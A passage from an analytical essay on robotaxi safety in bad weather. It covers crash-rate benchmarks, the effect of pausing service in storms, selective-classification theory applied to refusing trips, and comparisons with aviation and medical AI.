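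The companies' written descriptions also leave things out. Jang had a language model judge from the descriptions alone which crashes people would normally report to the police. The structured data recorded an airbag deployment in 112 cases, which should have been enough to count them as reportable, but the model rejected 20 of them because the description never mentioned the airbag. A search of the descriptions for floodwater would probably miss cases too.

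The number of times other drivers hit a car from behind can stand in for the missing mileage, because it depends largely on how much that car is on the road. Among the more severe rear-end crashes, Jang found that automated vehicles struck another vehicle 0.12 times as often as they were struck, whereas the ratio for human drivers is 1. Researchers could calculate this ratio separately for wet and dry roads.

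The result would be hard to trust, though, because drivers behind a robotaxi also skid more on wet roads and would hit it more often per mile in rain. The method would then overestimate how far the robotaxi had driven in rain and make it look safer there than it is. Scanlon and colleagues doubt that the method suits automated driving at all, because the software controls every part of the driving and could affect any type of crash.

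### An early study of crashes in rain

The best-known result on rain comes from *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024). Abdel-Aty and Ding matched each of 548 California crashes involving automated vehicles with five crashes of human-driven vehicles at the same or a similar location, on the same day of the week and at a similar time of day. The odds that a crash had happened in rain were 0.335 times as high for automated vehicles as for human-driven ones, with a 95% interval of 0.195 to 0.577. They interpret this to mean that automated vehicles are less likely to crash in rain, and suggest radar as one reason.

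However, they compared crashes with other crashes, not with miles. Leaving aside their adjustments for other factors, the odds ratio is

$$\text{OR} = \frac{e_A\,m_A}{e_H\,m_H}$$

where $e$ is the ratio of rainy miles to dry miles, and $m$ is the number of times by which rain multiplies the crash rate. The subscripts stand for automated vehicles and human drivers. If rain raises the risk equally for both, but automated vehicles drive a third as much in rain relative to dry weather, the odds ratio is 0.33. That almost exactly matches the published result, without any advantage in rain. The data ran to mid-2023, and Waymo's and Cruise's 2022 permits for paid rides excluded heavy rain, so some avoidance is likely.

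In the raw data, rain was present in 11% of the automated-vehicle crashes and 5% of the human ones. The 11% includes driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's. Abdel-Aty and Ding's breakdown implies a share of about 4% or 5% for automated driving systems alone, much the same as for humans. The apparent advantage therefore emerged only after the matching and an adjustment for ten other variables. Two of those variables describe how badly people were hurt, which is a consequence of the crash. The estimate may still be right, but it depends heavily on the model.

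The same weakness affects the study's most striking result, that the odds of a crash being at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high for automated vehicles. Low sun could explain this, but so could automated vehicles driving more at those hours than the study's matching accounts for.

More recent work hasn't filled the gap. Jang's insurance model includes the share of operating hours in rain or fog as a possible influence on claims, but it uses crashes from only four cities, too few to separate the effect of rain from other differences between cities such as Phoenix and San Francisco.

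### How much weather raises the risk for human drivers

The effect of bad weather on human drivers is better understood than its effect on robotaxis. In 2008, Lin Qiu and Wilfrid Nixon pooled several decades of studies and estimated that rain raises the crash rate by 71% and the injury rate by 49%, while snow raises them by 84% and 75%. In 2019, Scott Stevens and colleagues used weather radar to determine whether rain or snow was falling at the time and place of fatal crashes across the United States. They found that precipitation raised the risk of a fatal crash by 34% overall, and that heavy precipitation multiplied it by about two and a half.

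Daniel Eisenberg and Kenneth Warner found in 2005 that US states had 45% more damage-only crashes on snowy days than on dry ones, and 23% more crashes with non-fatal injuries, but 7% fewer fatal crashes. People drive more slowly in snow, and some stay at home. The first snowy day of the season had 14% more fatal crashes than other snowy days. A robotaxi company that assumed human drivers are twice as dangerous in snow would therefore set itself too easy a target for deaths.

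### The effect of sitting out storms

A robotaxi fleet that pauses for storms drives in easier conditions than the human drivers it is compared with, some of whom drive through them. In an example with invented rates, human drivers crash 4 times per million miles in ordinary weather and 8 times in storms. They do 5% of their driving in storms, so their average is 4.2. A robotaxi fleet that has never driven in a storm crashes twice per million miles in ordinary weather, and that rate is compared with the human average of 4.2.

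| Comparison | Fleet | Humans | Fleet's rate is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet in ordinary weather, humans in all weather | 2.0 | 4.2 | 52% |
| Both in ordinary weather | 2.0 | 4.0 | 50% |
| Both in all weather, if the fleet's storm rate is 4 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 50% |
| Both in all weather, if the fleet's storm rate is 40 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 7% |

The mismatch in the first row exaggerates the fleet's advantage by only two percentage points. In general, it inflates the human benchmark by a factor of

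$$1 + p\,(k - 1)$$

where $p$ is the share of human miles in the weather that the fleet avoids, and $k$ is how many times as often people crash in that weather. With a $p$ of 5% and a $k$ of 2, correcting the benchmark would lower Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes to about 81%. For the mismatch to explain the whole reduction, storms would have to be about 90 times as dangerous for human drivers as ordinary weather. Nothing in the research on human drivers comes close to that, so selection by weather is a weak objection to Waymo's record in the conditions where it drives.

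The effect would be larger in a snowy city. If people there did 20% of their driving on snow and crashed twice as often per mile on it as they did otherwise, a fleet that drove as well as they did but stopped for snow would look 17% safer.

The last two rows of the example are a bigger concern because the fleet's published record would be the same in both cases, and no adjustment to the benchmark can distinguish them.

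A benchmark matched by time, place and weather would fix the smaller problem. It would be

$$B = \sum_c \frac{m_c}{M}\, h_c$$

where $c$ is a combination of place, hour and weather, $m_c$ is the fleet's mileage in it, $M$ is the fleet's total mileage, and $h_c$ is the human crash rate. In the example, storms would get a weight of zero and the benchmark would drop from 4.2 to 4.0. Waymo already does this for place. It says the main obstacle to doing more is a lack of data on human driving, since its traffic estimates are annual averages that can't even separate day from night.

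Police usually record the weather at each crash, but calculating a crash rate for bad weather also requires knowing how far people drive in it, and that information is missing. Researchers could estimate the distance by combining data from phones or cars with archived weather radar. They would have to use fairly broad categories of place, time and weather, because a single street during a single hour of heavy rain would have almost no crashes.

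### When refusing a trip prevents crashes

A matched benchmark doesn't count the crashes a company avoids by parking its cars before a storm. This seems unfair, since a passenger who stays at home can't end up in a flooded underpass. How much credit the company deserves depends on what people do when they can't get a ride.

Suppose that people make a fraction $f$ of the refused journeys in human-driven cars and cancel the rest. Human drivers crash at rate $h$ in the storm, and the robotaxis would have crashed at rate $s$. If the routes are the same length, pausing reduces the number of crashes when

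$$s > f\,h$$

If human drivers have a storm crash rate of 8, an invented figure, and half the riders cancel their journeys during a pause while the rest switch to human drivers, pausing prevents crashes when the robotaxis' own rate would have been above 4. A fleet with a storm crash rate of 6 would be safer than human drivers, but pausing it would still prevent crashes. If nine in ten riders switched to human drivers, the threshold would be 7.2, and pausing that fleet would cause extra crashes.

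Nobody seems to have measured $f$ for robotaxi riders, and it probably varies, since people cancel a trip to a restaurant more readily than a trip to work. Some people who can't get a car will walk or cycle, which is also risky in a storm. The formula also assigns no harm to a cancelled journey, which is wrong for someone who misses a hospital appointment.

### Measuring availability

Hours of service are a poor measure of availability if people want more rides in bad weather. If a service stops for a fraction $q$ of hours, and demand in those hours is $d$ times its usual level, the share of requests that go unserved is

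$$U = \frac{d\,q}{1 - q + d\,q}$$

If service stops for 5% of hours and demand doubles during those hours, the operator turns away 0.10/1.05, or about 9.5%, of ride requests. It could still truthfully advertise 95% availability. If demand triples, the share turned away is 13.6%.

A doubling of demand may be too high an estimate for ordinary rain. Abel Brodeur and Kerry Nield found in 2018 that New Yorkers took about 22% more Uber rides in rainy hours. With that increase, 6% of requests would go unserved. But completed rides understate demand, because they exclude people who gave up when they couldn't find a car. The increase could be much larger in a cloudburst, or smaller in a blizzard that keeps people at home.

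Operators have a similar problem with their own records. Riders who open the app and see that service has stopped may never enter a destination, so a count of ride requests would drop to almost nothing just when unmet demand was highest. Counting people who open the app would be better, although some will only be checking whether service is back.

Losing service in bad weather affects some riders more than others. A rider who owns a car can drive instead, but someone who sold theirs because the service was reliable in dry months may be stuck. A blind rider who prefers travelling without a stranger at the wheel loses that option. Someone who cycles on dry days and calls a robotaxi only when it rains could lose a large share of their robotaxi trips, even if the average rider loses few.

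If robotaxis normally carry a quarter of a city's ride-hailing passengers and the company pauses service in bad weather, human drivers would have a third more trips to cover even if demand didn't rise. Waiting times and fares would go up for all riders, including those who don't use robotaxis. The drivers would earn more, but some would have to drive in weather that the robotaxi company considered too dangerous for its own cars.

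### What operators would have to publish

Outsiders currently have only some of the data they would need to calculate operational reliability in each type of weather.

| Data needed | What outsiders could calculate | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet mileage by area and hour | Crash rates in rain, fog and snow | Waymo gives totals by area |
| App openings and requests by hour | Share of demand unserved | No comparable series |
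| Accepted trips that were completed, cut short or rescued | Safe completion | News reports and riders' posts |
| Start, end, area and reason for each pause | Availability by type of weather | App notices and news reports |

Waymo already releases its mileage for map squares of roughly a square kilometre, added up over long periods. If it released the same totals by hour, outsiders could use archived radar to work out how many miles were driven in heavy rain. Scanlon and colleagues point out that detailed location data can compromise privacy, and an hourly total for a quiet district at 4 a.m. might reveal one person's trip. Publishing citywide mileage for each band of rainfall instead would avoid this risk.

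Trip completion is harder to standardise. Knudsen's ride in Atlanta, which ended with a human driver picking her up, shouldn't count as a safe completion, and neither should a ride that leaves a passenger at the edge of a flood. Operators would need a common definition of completion, such as reaching the requested destination without a rescue and within twice the estimated time.

Publishing rain mileage alone would be a useful start, and Waymo has probably driven enough in rain to allow a comparison with human drivers. If 5% of its miles were in rain and it crashed at its overall rate, the fleet would have had around 9 injury crashes in those miles. Human drivers would have had around 75, using Qiu and Nixon's estimate of how much rain raises injury rates. Even if rain tripled Waymo's rate, the difference would be clear. Waymo already lists the federal report number for each crash, so outsiders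 can look up which ones happened in rain, and they need only the rain mileage to calculate a rate.

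## What weather limits show about deploying learned systems

Rain mileage would show how well Waymo's cars drive in the rain the company accepts, but not whether it refuses the right trips. For more than half a century, machine-learning researchers have studied when a system should refuse an input, mostly for software that labels images or documents. Their results apply fairly directly to an operator's decision to accept or refuse a trip, but much less well once the car is moving.

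### Chow's rule and the risk-coverage curve

Some classifiers can decline to answer. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when they should. Suppose an error costs 1 and a refusal costs $c$. If $e(x)$ is the chance that the best available answer to input $x$ is wrong, answering costs $e(x)$ on average. The software should therefore refuse whenever

$$e(x) > c$$

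The rule for pausing service, $qL > v$, is the same rule in different units. Dividing by $L$ gives $q > v/L$, so $c = v/L$, the cost of refusing a trip divided by the cost of a stuck car. With the earlier figures of $30 and $2,000, $c$ is 1.5%.

The estimates need to be accurate only near the threshold. If $c$ is 0.2, software that is more than 80% sure should answer, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it makes no difference whether it is 88% or 96% sure. Likewise, a robotaxi operator needs good safety estimates for rain in which the decision to drive is close, which is where it has the least data. It doesn't need to know exactly how safe driving is on a sunny day.

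El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe the trade-off with two quantities:

$$\phi = P(g(x) = 1), \qquad R = P(\text{error} \mid g(x) = 1)$$

The function $g$ is 1 when the system accepts an input and 0 when it refuses. *Coverage*, $\phi$, is the share of inputs it accepts, and *selective risk*, $R$, is the error rate on those inputs. For a robotaxi service, coverage is availability, and selective risk is the share of accepted trips that end in a crash or another failure. The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage as the system becomes less strict.

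In an example with invented numbers, a service gets 10,000 ride requests. If it accepted them all, 4 of the 8,000 trips in dry weather would fail, along with 6 of the 1,500 in light rain, 20 of the 400 in heavy rain, and 30 of the 100 requested while streets are flooding.

| Trips accepted | Coverage | Failures | Failure rate of accepted trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 60 | 0.60% |
| All except during street flooding | 99% | 30 | 0.30% |
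| Dry weather and light rain | 95% | 10 | 0.11% |
| Dry weather only | 80% | 4 | 0.05% |

Refusing the worst 1% of trips halves the number of failures. Refusing trips in light rain as well as heavy rain prevents 6 more failures but turns away another 1,500 riders, or 250 per failure prevented. Under Chow's rule with $c$ at 1.5%, the service accepts trips in light rain, where 0.4% fail, and refuses trips in heavy rain, where 5% fail.

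These gains depend on ranking the trips correctly. If the software mistakes all 100 flood trips for light rain, it refuses only the 400 heavy-rain trips, and 40 of the 9,600 it accepts fail, a rate of 0.42%, or about four times what the operator expected. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) calls an error on an accepted input a "silent" failure. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

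*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a method that lets the user choose a maximum error rate, then sets how confident the network must be to answer so that it stays within that rate with high probability. On a standard set of photographs, the method could guarantee that the right label was missing from the network's five best guesses at most 2% of the time it answered, but it answered for only about 60% of the photographs. The guarantee holds only if new photographs come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold, so an operator that sets its threshold in ordinary weather has no such guarantee in a storm.

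### What a limit needs in order to work

Software that declines to label a photograph can stop there, but a robotaxi that declines to continue is still on the road. Three things assumed in the theory therefore have to be engineered. First, someone has to describe the boundary, because otherwise there is no $g$ to apply. Second, the car or the operator has to detect that the boundary has been crossed while there is still time to act. Third, the alternative to continuing has to be safer than continuing, or refusing does more harm than the error it prevents.

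If $b$ is the share of dangerous situations that the written boundary excludes, $d$ is the chance of detecting one of those in time, and $a$ is the chance that the alternative then turns out to be safe, the limit protects people in a fraction

$$F = b\,d\,a$$

of dangerous situations.

Robotaxi companies can define a limit clearly when it is a street, a speed or a time of day. Weather limits are harder to define, partly because a moving car can't measure the depth of a puddle, and partly because the training data may not cover every condition a limit allows. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes a hypothetical model trained on dry roads and wet ones, but not on roads that are still damp after rain. The model might treat a damp road as completely dry or completely wet. An operational design domain (ODD) that allows everything from dry weather to heavy rain includes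 that damp road, even though the training data doesn't. Training data can also have gaps that a rainfall limit in millimetres per hour wouldn't bring to mind, such as what people wear. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain, when people may wear yellow raincoats, nor construction zones.

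The evidence on timely detection is mixed. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area on 20 April, the day floodwater carried a Waymo into a creek. EVwire reports that another empty Waymo had to be recovered from high water in the city earlier that month, so Waymo had both an official warning and a recent incident of its own to act on. Parking the fleet at every flash flood warning might have prevented the San Antonio accident, but it would have been too late in Atlanta, where the streets flooded before any alert. The car is supposed to detect hazards that the alerts miss, but Koopman warns that learned models tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so a car may not request help in the situations where it most needs it.

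A safe alternative is easiest to find before a trip starts. When Waymo closed its Bay Area service before Thanksgiving, ABC News reported, officials were asking people to avoid nonessential travel, so many of the refused trips were ones the city didn't want people to take. During a trip, the usual alternative is to stop. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who has advised NHTSA, wrote in a 2023 IEEE Spectrum essay that stopping when the software can't resolve its uncertainty is an important safety feature, but that companies have found these stops unexpectedly hard to manage. Two years later, a power failure in San Francisco showed this difficulty when some Waymos stopped in the middle of intersections.

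Refusing trips will also do more harm if people come to rely on robotaxis. Walker Smith and Wansley (2026), two law professors, want regulators to make robotaxi companies keep a fleet large enough for emergencies. But some emergencies are storms, and a large fleet is of little use in a storm if the company keeps it off the road. A city that expects robotaxis to help with a hurricane evacuation would need to know well in advance in what weather they will stop running.

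### How one storm can defeat all three

A weather limit's boundary, detection and alternative tend to fail on the same days. Suppose each works perfectly on 95 days out of 100 and half the time on the other five, which are stormy. Each then works 97.5% of the time on average, and multiplying the three averages gives an estimate that the limit protects people in 93% of dangerous situations. But if nearly all of those situations arise on the stormy days, the true figure is close to $0.5^3$, or 12.5%, even if the three fail independently on those days.

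Rachael Knudsen's ride through the Atlanta flood comes close to a real example. A depth limit would have been little use under the bridge. Neither the alerts nor, apparently, the car detected the flooding in time, and the car then pulled over into a flooded car park. A company that had tested its depth limits, alerts and stopping manoeuvres separately on ordinary wet days could have passed all three tests and still had all three fail on the same ride.

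### Is withdrawing service good engineering?

Waymo presents its advance pauses as prudence. In May it said it had stopped service in Texas "out of an abundance of caution", according to the Associated Press. San Francisco's mayor publicly thanked the company for its November pause. Chow's rule supports this view, because refusing a trip whose expected loss is too high is the best decision even for an excellent driver. Airlines cancel flights before storms for the same reason.

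A pause can be the right decision and still show that the cars have a problem. Waymo refuses every trip in a region because it can't tell from its cars or its forecasts which few streets will flood. In the table, an operator that can't distinguish heavy rain from street flooding has to refuse 500 trips to avoid the 30 flood failures, though this also avoids the 20 failures in heavy rain. An operator that could tell them apart would refuse only 100. The breadth of a pause is therefore a rough measure of how poorly the operator can rank its trips by risk.

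### Brittleness behind a good average

Koopman and Cummings are the best-known critics of the view that good average results are enough. In the same essay, Cummings argues that the networks in self-driving cars, like those in chatbots, make statistical guesses without understanding the context, so they can fail in ways that a person would not. Koopman argues that the total risk from rare events can be large even if each kind hardly ever happens, because there may be so many kinds (a *heavy tail*).

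The argument can be made more precise. If events of kind $i$ happen at a rate of $\lambda_i$ per mile, then after $n$ miles of data, the rate at which a fleet meets kinds it has never recorded is, on average,

$$U = \sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i n}$$

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare situation, each of which happens once in 100 million miles, so the fleet meets one of them about every 10,000 miles. After 200 million miles, it has recorded 86% of the kinds and meets a new one only about once every 74,000 miles. After two billion miles, it has met almost all of them. Suppose instead there are a million kinds, each of which happens once in 10 billion miles. The total rate is the same, but after two billion miles the fleet still meets a new kind about once every 12,000 miles. More data would solve the problem in the first case but barely help in the second. Nobody seems to know which case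 is closer to real driving, though Koopman thinks it is the second.

Rare events become more visible as a fleet grows. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman expects each tenfold increase in fleet size to turn a new set of quirks into problems. If each car drives 100 miles a day, a fleet of 100 would encounter a once-in-10-million-mile event about every three years, while a fleet of 4,000 would encounter one every 25 days. Some of Waymo's trouble in 2026 therefore probably reflects more exposure rather than worse software.

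The floods are good evidence for part of this criticism. Waymo had an excellent injury record over more than 200 million miles, and it still had to recall all its driverless cars because of how they responded to water. But Koopman also says that, equipment faults aside, any mistake by an automated vehicle is by definition an edge case on which it had too little training. That seems too broad. If the San Antonio accident came from a badly chosen threshold in the planning software, Waymo could fix it by changing the threshold, without needing thousands of recordings of floods.

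Avoiding storms can explain only a small part of Waymo's safety advantage, so the claim that good averages hide the problem needs qualifying. David Zipper of MIT, quoted in Tech Brew (2026), wrote that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. That now looks too sceptical for ordinary weather, but it is still true for trips in floods.

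Koopman thinks robotaxis can work as a partnership between software and remote staff if the car can detect when it needs help and the staff understand the situation, have the time and controls to resolve it, and rarely make mistakes. He also wants companies to plan for many cars needing help at once. This is probably the most practical of the critics' proposals, because a company can hire and train people for a surge without first solving perception in heavy rain.

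### Whether broader training would remove the limits

Tesla and Wayve, a British company that develops end-to-end driving models, expect most limits to disappear as models learn from more varied driving. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said in 2025 that customers' cars could provide the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day. Wayve said that year that it had driven in 90 cities in 90 days, with safety drivers on board, including many cities where its model had never trained. A model that generalises this well doesn't need examples of every kind of rare event, so the formula above would overstate the danger. The results for large pretrained image networks, which lost very little accuracy in snow by day, also support the companies' view.

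Waymo disagrees, although it also trains large models. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said that deploying driverless cars safely at scale takes more than better AI (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has also called the idea of turning driver assistance into full autonomy a "false summit", which Lambert interprets as a criticism of Tesla (*Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has an obvious interest in this view, since a shortcut would help competitors catch up.

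Results on the road don't yet favour Tesla. Its Austin robotaxis had 14 crashes between their launch in mid-2025 and January 2026, and Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* puts their crash rate at nearly four times that of human drivers. The comparison is rough, because several of the crashes were very minor and one was a collision between a bus and a stationary Tesla. None of the crash descriptions lists weather as a cause. Still, Tesla's robotaxis did not have a good safety record in Austin, where the weather is mostly fine, even though its fleet can draw on the most varied training data.

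Retraining may also be less reliable than it sounds. Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that end-to-end learning makes unwanted behavior harder to remove, because engineers must find data that will change it. He expects generated training data to help but not to be enough.

Broader training will probably remove many of the limits caused by unfamiliar scenes, such as a street covered in light snow. But it can't reveal the depth of muddy water on an unmapped road, restore grip on ice or supply tow trucks. A good test of Tesla's and Wayve's view would be whether a model trained on varied weather but no floods stops before deep water and drives through shallow puddles. Neither company seems to have published such a test.

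### Aviation and medicine

Aviation regulators have adopted the ODD for learned systems. In *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define an ODD for the learned component and to have the system monitor whether its inputs stay within the range and distribution for which its performance is assured. Monitoring the distribution goes further than checking a list of weather limits.

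Ordinary flying also shows how to guarantee an alternative when a plane can't land as planned. A standard instrument landing generally requires at least 550 m of visibility along the runway, measured by instruments beside it. A pilot who still can't see the runway or its lights about 60 m above the ground must climb away, and the plane normally carries enough fuel to reach another airport. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so planners have to arrange the alternative before take-off. Robotaxi companies could do the same by choosing stopping places on high ground before a storm and keeping every car within reach of one.

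The comparison with aviation fails because a city has far more places to monitor than an airport, and a robotaxi has no driver on board to take over. An airport can afford to put instruments beside each runway, but a city has thousands of dips and underpasses, and almost none has a water gauge. The European guidance covers systems that assist or work with a human, so a pilot can take over when the software reaches its limit.

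In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a learned system that decides, without a specialist, whether photographs of the retina show diabetic eye disease. It is intended for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and it gives no result if the photographs are too poor. In the 900-person trial that supported the authorisation, it could give a result for about 96% of participants. It identified 87% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it. The trial reported both coverage and risk, which no robotaxi company does for weather.

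Refusals can be much more common in everyday use. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes a similar Google system in Thailand. It rejected 21% of 1,838 images in its first six months, partly because nurses took the photographs in poorly lit rooms. Patients whose images it rejected had to see a specialist, which for some meant a long journey. The two refusal rates aren't directly comparable, since one counts people and the other images. Like a robotaxi service in its first wet season, the Thai clinics often faced conditions that had been rare in development.

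However, rejecting a medical image is much safer than a robotaxi refusing to drive on. The nurse can take another photograph, and most patients can wait days for a specialist without harm. A rejected image at one clinic also doesn't delay patients at another, whereas a hundred robotaxis that stop in the same storm can block ambulances.
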